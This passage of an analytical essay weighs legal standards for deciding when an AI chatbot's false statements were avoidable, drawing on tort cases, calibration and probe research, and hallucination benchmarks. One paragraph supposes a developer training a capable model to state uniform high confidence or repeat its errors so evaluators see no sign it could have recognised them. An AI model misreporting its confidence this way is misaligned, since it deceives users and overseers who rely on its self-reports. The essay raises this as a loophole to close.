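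The standard may also have to vary by place. Rane describes AI that looks for poachers in drone footage of African national parks. Farmers near the parks often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and a system built in an American laboratory might report such a farmer as a poacher. A competent local ranger would know to consider that the shooter might be a farmer protecting livestock.

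This flexibility makes the standard more complicated. A general chatbot is used for thousands of tasks, so evaluators have to classify each question before they know which bar applies. If a runner asks whether to take ibuprofen before a marathon, the developer might call it a sports question and the runner a medical one. Developers would have an incentive to argue for the lower bar each time, and results would be harder to predict as the number of domains grew.

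Numerical limits also go out of date. Biometric Update reported that NIST's change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 reflected improvements in the technology. The old limit had come to demand less than good scanners could deliver. The revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, and the previous major revision was in 2017 (NIST, 2025). Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported that a private certifier was still publishing its matching criteria almost a year after the final text. A limit on chatbots' errors set in 2017 would have predated GPT-3 by three years.

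A standard based on what a competent person would do goes out of date less easily, because competent people change how they work. A careful journalist now checks a name online in seconds, and evaluators can expect the same of a news chatbot without waiting for a rule change.

Regulators could instead tighten a numerical limit on a published schedule. NIST's tenfold change, spread evenly from 2017 to 2025, would have meant cutting the permitted rate by about 25% a year. Developers could plan for such cuts, but regulators would have to guess the pace of progress. Almost every system would pass if they guessed too low, and none could pass if they guessed too high.

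Regular reviews would avoid the guesswork, but anyone who adopts them accepts much of the argument for a state-of-the-art standard. A regulator who tightens a limit because systems have improved is setting the requirement for one system according to what others can do. The limit is fixed only between reviews, though this still helps developers, who know which number applies when their system makes a statement. But the regulator has to keep measuring how current systems perform, which is also the main work of running a state-of-the-art standard.

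## Judging each model by its own abilities

Under a model-relative standard, a falsehood is avoidable only if the model that produced it could have recognised it as false. Copilot would probably still be at fault for its mistake about the pope. Asked whether a man who died in April could be pope in May, it would almost certainly have answered correctly, so it seems to have had the ability but not used it. But if a much smaller model had made the same mistake because it couldn't work out that a pope's death leaves the office vacant, an evaluator would have to excuse the mistake, even though it misinformed the user just as badly.

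### Whether fairness applies to a product

The argument for excusing the small model is that nobody deserves blame for failing to do the impossible. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the criminal law should punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. Negligence law is harsher, because it holds even Holmes's "hasty and awkward" man to the same standard of care as everyone else, though people can still feel sorry for him.

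It is harder to feel that fairness requires judging a product by its own abilities. When a regulator fines a developer, the developer pays and the model loses nothing. The developer could often have prevented a falsehood that its model had no means of recognising, by using a better model, connecting the model to a database or limiting it to easier questions. If fairness to the developer is the concern, evaluators should consider what the developer could have done.

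Evans and colleagues also appeal to fairness, but they are concerned with errors that no AI of the period could have caught. A company can't avoid those errors by choosing a different model. The argument is much weaker when a better model was available and the company chose a cheaper one.

The argument is stronger for a volunteer who publishes a small model for free and cannot control how others use it. But legislators could protect such volunteers more directly by holding only the deployer responsible.

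A better reason to examine a model's own abilities is that they help identify the errors that were easiest to avoid. If a model has some signal that its answer is doubtful, the developer only needs to make the model act on that signal, not build a more capable one.

### Stated confidence

Kadavath and colleagues asked in 2022 whether language models know which of their own answers are correct. The most direct test is to ask the model how confident it is. In *ConfidenceBench* (mid-2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that it was right.

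They graded these probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. A model that guessed at random among four options and reported a 25% chance of being right would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367. It nearly always reported either about 25% or more than 80%, and these figures had little relation to whether its answer was right.

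If evaluators relied on such figures, they would be more lenient with the model that is worse at estimating its own accuracy. Suppose Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite gave a user the same false answer. Evaluators could fault Opus 4.6 if it was only 40% confident and did not tell the user, but they would have to excuse Flash-Lite if it reported 95% confidence.

The test has limits too. Its 200 questions are all in English, and a model's short multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to its longer responses. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the reported probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows the prompt's instructions rather than how uncertain it is.

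Other research supports this last caution. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have an internal signal of whether they are right, but that it is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Training can also change the stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model initially stated confidence above 50% for almost all of its wrong answers. After training that penalised overconfident errors, it stated 50% or less for most of them. A model that states high confidence in a wrong answer may therefore have been able to recognise the error, and its developer may not have trained it to report the doubt.

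*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it says. How unsure a model must be before it should decline to answer depends on how harmful it is to withhold useful answers.

### Agreement across repeated answers

An evaluator can also ask the model the same question many times. If its answers vary, it was presumably unsure. But models often repeat their errors, so consistent answers don't show that the model had no reason for doubt.

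*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version that reasoned step by step was wrong in 28% of the cases where it was this consistent.

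The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the study on 48 questions, using known model versions, and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than a smaller model in the same family but no more accurate. Both models date from 2025 and, unlike most leading models now, don't reason at length before answering.

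*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that reasoning makes errors rarer but more repetitive. The study used two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. With reasoning on, the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over five tests. But when a model gave two wrong answers to the same problem, they were more likely to match. The chance of a match rose in all ten comparisons, including from 30% to 49% for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems.

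Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this weakens agreement as a test. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors a model repeated every time from those that varied. They scored several detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For one Llama model on science questions, a detector based on disagreement scored 0.88 on the errors that varied but only 0.46 on the repeated ones.

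Disagreement among a model's answers is therefore fairly good evidence that it could have recognised its uncertainty, but agreement is poor evidence that it couldn't. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that combining agreement with stated confidence worked better than either alone, but the average scores were still mostly between 0.7 and 0.86.

### Signals from inside the model

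Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small program that learns to predict from this activity whether an answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues trained probes on questions with known answers. For the same Llama model, the probe scored 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.79 on repeated errors, so it picked up something that agreement had missed. The score dropped to 0.73 on repeated errors from questions unlike those used to train it. Tan and colleagues tested short answers from fairly small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

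Probes can work on larger models and longer texts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used them to flag invented names and other details while models with up to 70 billion parameters were writing. A developer could use such a probe to stop a legal assistant before it finished citing a nonexistent case.

Some later work has found that probes add less than they seem to. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), most of their apparent advantage is already present in the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which a developer can read without a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that these probabilities detected errors about as well as probes, or better, in all but the smallest models. It also found that attempts to correct the errors by altering the models'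 internal activity failed in all seven models.

A model may recognise that an answer is doubtful without having a better one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe scored only 0.61 at predicting whether a model would correct its own mistake. A model that recognises the doubt can still say that it is unsure, so its lack of a better answer matters less for negligence.

These scores measure how well a detector sorts large numbers of answers, and they are much less informative about any one answer. Suppose a probe flags 70% of a chatbot's false answers and 20% of its true ones. If 50 of every 1,000 answers are false, it will flag 35 false answers and 190 true ones, so fewer than one in six flagged answers will be false. If the probe would have flagged a disputed statement, an evaluator has some evidence that the statement was doubtful, but not enough to conclude that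 the system should have withheld it.

### A model that is usually right

A model's abilities are especially hard to define when it usually answers a question correctly but occasionally gets it wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) studies such lapses with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in groups of four close variants, and each group started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The results therefore exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

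The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a success on any of four tries counted, all five scored 100%. When they had to be right every time and on every variant in a group, they averaged 86%. These models could evidently answer the questions but didn't do so consistently.

The philosopher J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. The golfer means that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, not that he would have on a calmer day or with a better club. Holing the next twenty putts from the same spot would support his claim. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gives the right answer to a question on 97 of 100 tries could have given it on the other three.

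Courts treat human lapses similarly. A driver who has stopped at a junction every morning for ten years has no defence when she fails to stop once. But she could have paid more attention that morning, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a chatbot whose answers vary because it picks each word partly at random.

The equivalent is probably a precaution that the developer could have built in. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent. If the system asks itself the question three times and gives the majority answer, it will be wrong only when at least two of the three tries fail:

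3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.0026

Errors fall from 30 in every 1,000 answers to fewer than 3, with about three times as much computation. The occasional error was therefore avoidable in practice, if the answer mattered enough to justify the extra computation.

Taking the majority of three answers doesn't work for a question that the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right on 40% of tries and its wrong answers all match, the majority will be right only 35% of the time. A model that scores 97% overall may get most questions right every time and a few wrong nearly every time, so the evaluator needs its success rate on the disputed question. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's success barely changed over ten attempts at each task. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6, two Chinese open-weight models, often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. Their failures were therefore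 more often lapses, while Astra's were more often on tasks that it couldn't do.

Longer reasoning is another possible precaution, but Kelly and colleagues found that it helped far less with visual perception than with text. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

The model-relative standard thus treats lapses more severely than persistent errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes two versions of a Llama model that made the same mistake on a medical question. One gave different answers when the wording of the question changed, and the other gave the same wrong answer each time. An evaluator would be more likely to fault the first, because only it showed signs of uncertainty that it could have reported, even though the second would mislead every patient who asked.

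### The incentive to deploy weak systems

Evans and colleagues reject the model-relative standard, which judges a falsehood by how capable and careful the particular system is. They argue that unscrupulous companies could benefit under this standard from deploying "(seemingly) weak systems". A company that paid for a better model would be held responsible for more of that model's errors.

The word "seemingly" raises a further problem, because a company could train a capable model to report high confidence in everything, or to repeat its mistakes consistently, and evaluators would then find little sign that it could have recognised them. The confidence training described above encouraged honest reports, but nothing obvious prevents a developer from training a model to give misleading ones. A company could also avoid looking for evidence. If it never builds a probe, it will have no record of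 what the probe would have flagged.

The best argument for a fixed standard is that using a weak model for a hard job is itself careless. Someone who would judge each model by its own abilities can make the same argument. The Roman jurist Gaius held a mule driver liable when he was too weak to hold back his bolting animals, because nobody should take on a task if he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness will endanger others. Similarly, an evaluator could excuse a weak pharmacy chatbot and still blame its owner for using it.

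In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. The English Court of Appeal held him to the standard of the post he filled, despite his inexperience, but accepted that he had met it by asking a more senior doctor to check his work. It found the senior doctor negligent for missing the mistake. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the mistake had caused the baby's injury.) A weak model that passes hard questions to a pharmacist is in much the same position as the junior doctor.

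This reply closes most of the loophole, but it also gives up most of the model-relative standard. To decide that a model was too weak for a job, an evaluator needs to know how good a model the job requires. That level has to come from a fixed standard or from what other systems can do, not from the model's own abilities. The reply also works best when the model has a definite job. A pharmacy chatbot's purpose is fairly clear, but people ask a general assistant about anything, and its developer can always say the assistant wasn't meant to handle the disputed question.

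### Children, learners and experts

Courts adjust the standard for some people, most readily for children. In *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two 15-year-old English schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers when a ruler snapped and a fragment blinded one girl in one eye. The Court of Appeal judged the other girl by what an ordinarily prudent 15-year-old would have foreseen, and found her not negligent. But American courts hold children to the adult standard when they do dangerous things that normally only adults do. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), the Supreme Court of Minnesota applied it to a 12-year-old driving a motorboat.

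The reasons for leniency toward children don't carry over well to AI. Children can't help being young, everyone gets the same allowance as a child, and other people can usually see that they are dealing with a child. But a company chooses which model to use, and a user often can't tell how capable it is. A weak chatbot that gives legal or medical advice is more like the child in the motorboat, who is held to an adult standard.

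English law makes no allowance for a learner driver's inexperience. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), Mrs Weston was having her third driving lesson with Mr Nettleship when she failed to straighten the wheel after a turn. The car hit a lamp post and broke his kneecap. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. Lord Denning said of the learner that "his incompetent best is not good enough", and he openly treated her compulsory insurance as a reason to place the loss on her.

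Nettleship knew that his pupil was a beginner, and one of the judges, Lord Justice Salmon, doubted that an instructor could normally demand skill he knew his pupil lacked. The High Court of Australia adopted a similar view in 1986 but abandoned it in 2008. A company's "experimental" label on a chatbot is a weak reason to lower the standard if even a driving instructor, who knew far more about the risk than a chatbot user does, could hold a learner to the normal one. But Nettleship received only half his damages because he shared control of the car, and a user who ignores a clear warning might likewise bear part of a loss.

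Courts do take exceptional ability into account when it counts against the defendant. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* includes skill or knowledge beyond that of most people among the circumstances to consider when judging whether someone was reasonably careful. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a toolsetter died of cancer caused by the oil that soaked his clothes at work. The factory's doctor knew of the danger, but the company hadn't warned its workers or arranged regular examinations. The judge held that an employer with more than average knowledge of a risk may have to take more than average precautions, and found the company liable.

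### Letting ability raise the bar but not lower it

Legislators could treat AI systems in the same way. They would set a minimum level of care for each job, and any greater ability that a system had would raise the level for that system:

required care = the higher of (the minimum for the job, the care this system was able to take)

A weak pharmacy chatbot would have to meet the minimum standard whatever its limitations. A strong one would also be at fault for an error that the minimum standard doesn't cover if it had shown that it could recognise the error, as Copilot did by contradicting itself.

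Under this rule, developers can't excuse errors below the minimum by saying their model is weak, but some of the incentive that worries Evans and colleagues remains. Suppose a strong chatbot makes 2 errors in 1,000 answers, both of which it could have recognised, and a weak one makes 20 that it couldn't. If 15 of the weak chatbot's errors fall below the minimum, its developer pays 15 penalties and the strong chatbot's developer pays 2. But if only 1 of the 20 falls below the minimum, the weak chatbot's developer pays just 1 penalty, despite ten times as many errors. The minimum therefore has to be demanding for the rule to reward better models.

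Developers might also avoid finding out what their models can recognise. To discourage this, evaluators could count abilities that a developer would have discovered through ordinary testing, as Gaius counted weaknesses that the mule driver ought to have known about. The evaluators would then need to know roughly what testing developers ordinarily do.

Evaluators should also be selective about what evidence justifies holding a system to a higher standard. A probe's score or a single stated probability is too unreliable. Self-contradiction, or a right answer on nearly every repeated try, is more convincing. Evaluators could also use follow-up questions, which Evans and colleagues suggest as a way for users to check doubtful statements. If a chatbot withdraws a false claim as soon as someone asks whether it is sure, it could probably have checked the claim before making it. Evaluators would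 also need to ask whether it is sure of its true claims, because a chatbot that withdraws everything under questioning hasn't recognised any error.

With these limits, the rule would add liability mainly for obvious lapses by capable systems. Most verdicts would still depend on the minimum, which legislators can't derive from the abilities of the model being judged.

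## Judging by the state of the art

If legislators can't base the minimum level of care on the model being judged, they can base it on other current systems. Under this state-of-the-art standard, evaluators ask whether AI systems available at the time could have avoided the falsehood, so the standard gets stricter as AI improves. Microsoft would have a weak defence of Copilot's answer about the pope if most chatbots in May 2025 could tell that Francis, who had died in April, was no longer pope.

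"The AI of the day" could mean the typical system, the average of all systems or the best one. Legal scholars have considered these options mainly for self-driving cars, and their proposals need some changes before evaluators can apply them to false statements.

### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott starts by noting that under current law, an injured person usually has to prove carelessness if a human was driving, but probably not if the car was automated. This gives a taxi company a reason to prefer human drivers even if they cause more accidents.

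Abbott shows why this matters with an example. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, and automated cars cause one per billion. If a human driver and an automated car each travel 10 billion miles, the human will cause 100 deaths and the automated car 10, for a total of 110. Making the automated car ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second automated car would reduce it to 20. Once machines are safer than people, the law can save more lives by encouraging people to use them than by pressing suppliers to make them even safer.

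Abbott would therefore replace strict liability with negligence for any supplier who proves that its machine is probably safer, on average, than a person doing the same task. Strict liability would apply again if, for example, Tesla predicted one death per 200 million miles and victims showed that the real figure was one per 50 million.

The argument also works for a chatbot that replaces helpline staff and makes fewer mistakes than they did. It is weaker for a general chatbot, because many of its users would otherwise have asked nobody and so received no false answer.

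Under Abbott's negligence test, courts would judge what the machine did rather than how its makers designed it. Abbott illustrates this with crane accidents. If a crane tips over in normal use, it is a defective product. If a human operator mistakes the drop-off point and lets a steel frame fall on a passer-by, the operator was careless. If an unmanned crane makes the same mistake, current law also treats it as a defective product, but Abbott would treat it like the operator, because it did the operator's job and failed in the same way. Abbott (2020) adds in *Reasonable Robots* that courts would find this test simpler to administer than one about design.

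Abbott's approach would be simple to apply to false statements, since evaluators can read what a chatbot wrote without knowing how its developer trained it. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, also favours negligence but argues that courts should examine the people who build and manage AI. It warns that focusing on the technology lets engineers "dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others". Evaluators can answer most of this objection by judging the statement first, as Abbott suggests, and examining the developer's choices when they decide who should pay.

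A machine that is safer on average may still be worse at particular tasks. Abbott gives the example of diagnostic software that outperforms doctors in general but is poor at detecting lung cancer. Because the software is safer on average, a court would apply negligence rather than strict liability, but the supplier would probably still be liable for missing a cancer that a doctor should have found.

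Abbott's most radical proposal is to hold people to the machine's standard once machines are safer and practical to use. Suppose a driver travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. However quickly she reacted, the driver would be liable if the same car would have stopped in about 100 feet under automated control. In *The Reasonable Robot Standard*, a mostly favourable review of Abbott's book, Conklin (2020) extends the proposal to medicine, where a doctor could be liable for not using AI to find a tumour that most doctors would have missed.

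Abbott accepts that it would be too harsh to apply this rule as soon as a machine becomes available, and exempts people in four situations:

- no such machine existed at the time of the accident
- the defendant couldn't get one
- it was prohibitively expensive
- there was an overriding reason not to automate, such as a regulation that required a human operator

Nobody would have to buy a perfectly safe car that cost $1 million, for example.

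Eventually, courts would also compare machines with one another. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, evidence that a self-driving Volvo would have stopped in time would count against the Audi's supplier, even if no human could have stopped in time. But Abbott doesn't want to treat a machine more harshly than a person in the same position. Where an exemption would protect a human defendant, he would hold the machine to the standard of a reasonable person.

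To make the same comparison for a chatbot, evaluators could give another chatbot the same question and information. The result would be harder to interpret than a stopping distance. A Volvo that stops in 90 feet has done better than an Audi that needs 110, but a chatbot that avoids a falsehood by refusing to answer hasn't clearly done better than one that gives a mostly correct answer.

### Customary, average or safest technology

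Abbott suggests that courts could set the reference point by the customary, average or safest technology in the industry, but doesn't choose among these.

If the standard were customary technology, a developer would have to take the precautions that most of its competitors take. Suppose most news chatbots search the web before naming the holder of an office. A developer whose chatbot answered without searching would then be at fault if the chatbot named the wrong person. Developers can usually find out what their competitors do and copy it, so they would know fairly well what the law required but would have little reason to do more.

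If courts used average technology as the standard, a developer would have to match the average error rate, which depends on whether the average is taken over systems or over answers. Suppose four chatbots have error rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%. The average over systems is 4%, so only the worst of the four fails. But if the best chatbot gives 90% of all answers and the others share the rest equally, the average over answers is 1.4%, and three of the four fail. Averaging over systems also has the strange result that adding a chatbot with a high error rate makes the standard easier for the others to meet.

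If courts took the safest available technology as the standard, a falsehood would be avoidable whenever the best available system would have avoided it. This standard protects listeners most, and it fits the wording of *Truthful AI*, which requires only that "an AI system" could feasibly have recognised the falsehood. But every developer except the leader would fail it, and the leader may be different in each subject. A developer can't match a competitor's new model on the day it comes out. If the penalties were large, smaller companies might leave the market, and the best system would then have less competition.

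Evaluators could reasonably start with common practice and use the best systems as evidence of what else was possible. A court did something similar in a 1932 case about tugboats.

### When most of an industry is careless

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge.

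The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a warning of fresh to strong winds that evening, but nobody on either tug heard it. The masters' own radio sets didn't work, and the tugs' owner had not supplied any. Four other tows had already taken shelter at the breakwater that day, partly because of a milder forecast in the morning.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the American judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs' owner liable for not supplying radios, even though only one tug line supplied them. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts therefore have to decide for themselves what care requires.

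The ruling doesn't require anyone to buy every new device. Hand noted that a radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if the owner maintained it, and warned of dangers the crew couldn't learn about any other way. Tugs pulling long strings of heavy barges especially needed warnings because they could manoeuvre so little. Since some owners already carried radios, the court could conclude that they were right and the others "too slack".

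Checking citations against a database of court decisions is a good modern equivalent of the radio. If one legal chatbot does this cheaply, the developer of another can't excuse an invented precedent by saying that most competitors don't check either. Probes that read a model's internal activity are a weaker example. They can flag more true answers than false ones, so they aren't yet as dependable as a working radio.

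Being ahead of its competitors doesn't prove that a developer was careful, because the leader in a careless industry may still have neglected a cheap precaution. Still, evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors helped it in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

### Diamantis's combined baseline

Diamantis proposes that an AI system be considered negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of thing. He includes people because there are often too few AI systems for a meaningful baseline.

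For false answers, the baseline would be:

baseline = (share of answers from humans × human error rate) + (share from AIs × AI error rate)

Suppose humans are wrong in 4% of their answers and AIs in 1%. When AIs give 10% of all answers, the baseline is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 1% = 3.7%. When they give 90%, it falls to 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.3%. A new chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time passes at first but fails once AIs give more than a third of the answers, even if neither humans nor AIs have become more accurate.

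Diamantis considers this movement an advantage, because companies would have an incentive to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall. They would have that incentive if a new system replaced a typical mixture of human and AI answers. But if a rural clinic replaces staff who are wrong 4% of the time with the chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time, its patients get fewer false answers even though the chatbot does worse than the 1.3% baseline. The incentive is right only if the clinic could have used one of the better systems instead, which Abbott's exemptions for price and availability are meant to determine.

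A dominant company can't pass by filling the market with its own mistakes, because any system that is worse than everyone else combined is also worse than an average that includes it. If the 3% chatbot gives half of all answers and everyone else averages 1%, the combined rate is 2%, and the chatbot still fails. But including the system makes the gap smaller, so an evaluator needs more data to be sure of it.

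A more serious problem is that the baseline applies to a system's overall record and not to its individual statements. In *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter asked Diamantis whether a company would escape liability for a fatal malfunction in its self-driving car if the system caused fewer accidents than the baseline. He said it would. By the same rule, Microsoft would not be liable for Copilot's contradiction if Copilot answered most other questions well. But if a system caused more accidents than the baseline, the company would be liable for the system's accidents, apparently including those that no system could have prevented.

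This makes Diamantis's rule unsuitable for deciding whether a particular falsehood was avoidable. Regulators might still use it to decide which systems are good enough to release. They would need data on human errors. Diamantis points out that American states already collect much of the data on driving accidents, but records of how often pharmacists or helpline staff give wrong answers are much harder to find.

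### The limits of scientific knowledge

European law measures a company against what experts know rather than what its competitors do. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

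The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products. The new one covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all.

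These limits exclude many of the losses that false statements cause. A patient injured because a chatbot gave the wrong dose might have a claim, which could include lost wages. A passenger who only loses money because of a wrong answer about fares would have to rely on some other law.

Izquierdo Grau's *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* calls the development-risk defence one of the pillars of product liability law. A manufacturer can escape liability under it by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Because the test is objective, a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. It can't rely on industry custom either, which makes the defence even stricter than Hand's ruling on an industry that has fallen behind.

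The defence also concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone knew how to fix it. Much will therefore depend on how broadly courts define the defect. Researchers have known for years that chatbots invent citations, so a developer could hardly argue that this defect was undiscoverable. It might do better if the court defined the defect narrowly, for example as a tendency to give one wrong dose when the user misspells a drug's name.

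Developers of online chatbots are also judged by what is known both at launch and for as long afterwards as they control the product, which includes being able to update it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore has to keep up with new research. National legislators can also remove the defence, either by keeping existing rules or by making new ones for specific categories of product.

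Under the directive, a product isn't defective for the sole reason that a better one already exists or appears later, which rules out one strict version of the state-of-the-art standard. The words "sole reason" seem to allow a court to consider the better product along with other evidence, but a developer wouldn't be liable merely because a competitor's chatbot got the same question right.

### How current systems perform

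Any version of the standard requires up-to-date measurements of how often AI systems make false statements. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes one of the most useful sets. Its questions cover business, health, law, science, software and the humanities, and it scores models on what they know and on whether they admit what they don't. It defines a model's hallucination rate as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

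The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are false.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the lowest rates at the start of November 2026 were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, at 54, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

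Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%, and its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% right and less than 5% wrong. An evaluator who wanted the "safest" system would choose a Gemini model, but a user who can easily check a chatbot's answers might prefer Fable 5.1 because it gets more of them right.

The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to which system is best. In September 2026, on an earlier version of the test, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, because it almost never answered a question that it would have got wrong. But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 led on net score in *AA-Omniscience*, with 44 and 43. Evaluators who used MiniCPM5-1B as the reference point would be asking other developers to make their chatbots refuse more questions rather than make them more knowledgeable.

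Cheaper or freely available models sometimes hallucinate less than leading ones. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a software developer's blog post, quotes Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates from June. GPT-5.5, which was the most accurate model in April, had a rate of 86%, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had a rate of 28%. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a rate of 94%, so being open-weight doesn't explain GLM-5.2's lower rate.

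The ranking also depends on the task. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports results from a test by the company Vectara in which models summarise documents. The small GPT-5.4 Mini hallucinated in 5.5% of cases, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Yet among the models CodingFleet compared, Opus 4.7 had the second-highest net score on the Artificial Analysis test. A developer who chose a model for a summarising tool by its general knowledge might choose badly. Evaluators should therefore compare systems on the kind of task that led to the falsehood.

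Rates like these overstate how often people receive false answers in everyday use. When Artificial Analysis updated its test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and a chatbot with web search can look up many facts that it doesn't know. Still, the 86 models tested at the update did almost equally well on the public and secret questions, which suggests that developers hadn't inflated their scores by training on the public ones.

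### How fast the bar moves

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best net score was 4.8. That month, Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

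The lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 17% in April 2026, compared with 4% in November. This comparison is less exact because the questions changed between the two dates.

A company that built its product on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 had chosen the best model on this test. Ten months later, the unchanged product was 31 points behind the leader. If evaluators set the standard by the safest technology, the company would have had to replace its model at least once within the year to meet it.

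Abbott isn't troubled by a standard that keeps getting stricter, because he expects machines to cause very few accidents by the time it becomes severe. That may turn out to be true of cars. Chatbots have improved quickly, but they still make many errors on difficult questions, so developers would face the stricter standard while falsehoods were still common. This is a reason to give developers time to adapt, but the standard should still rise, because the people given those falsehoods could by then have had a better answer.

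### Which systems count, and from what date

Evaluators could compare a chatbot with the systems that existed when its developer released it or with those that existed when it made the false statement. If they used the release date, a company could keep an old model running for years and never have to meet a higher standard. Using the date of the statement gives the company a reason to upgrade. *Truthful AI* also uses this date, since its definition refers to what was feasible when the system made the statement.

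Upgrading takes time, though. Suppose a better model is released on 1 September, and the next day a pharmacy's chatbot gives a wrong answer that the new model would have avoided. The pharmacy could not reasonably have tested and installed the new model overnight. If the chatbot gives the same answer the following March, the pharmacy has a much weaker excuse. The time allowed should also depend on the precaution, since a company can turn on web search in an afternoon but a hospital may need months to approve a new model.

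Unreleased models should generally not count as part of the state of the art. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Competitors could not have used it either, so Abbott's exemption for technology the defendant couldn't get would apply to them.

Unlike other developers, one that has a stronger, unreleased model could have used it to check its weaker model's answers. But penalising the developer for every error the stronger model would have caught might push it to release a dangerous model early. A narrower rule would be better, requiring the developer to correct a specific error if it has used the stronger model to test the weaker one and knows about that error.

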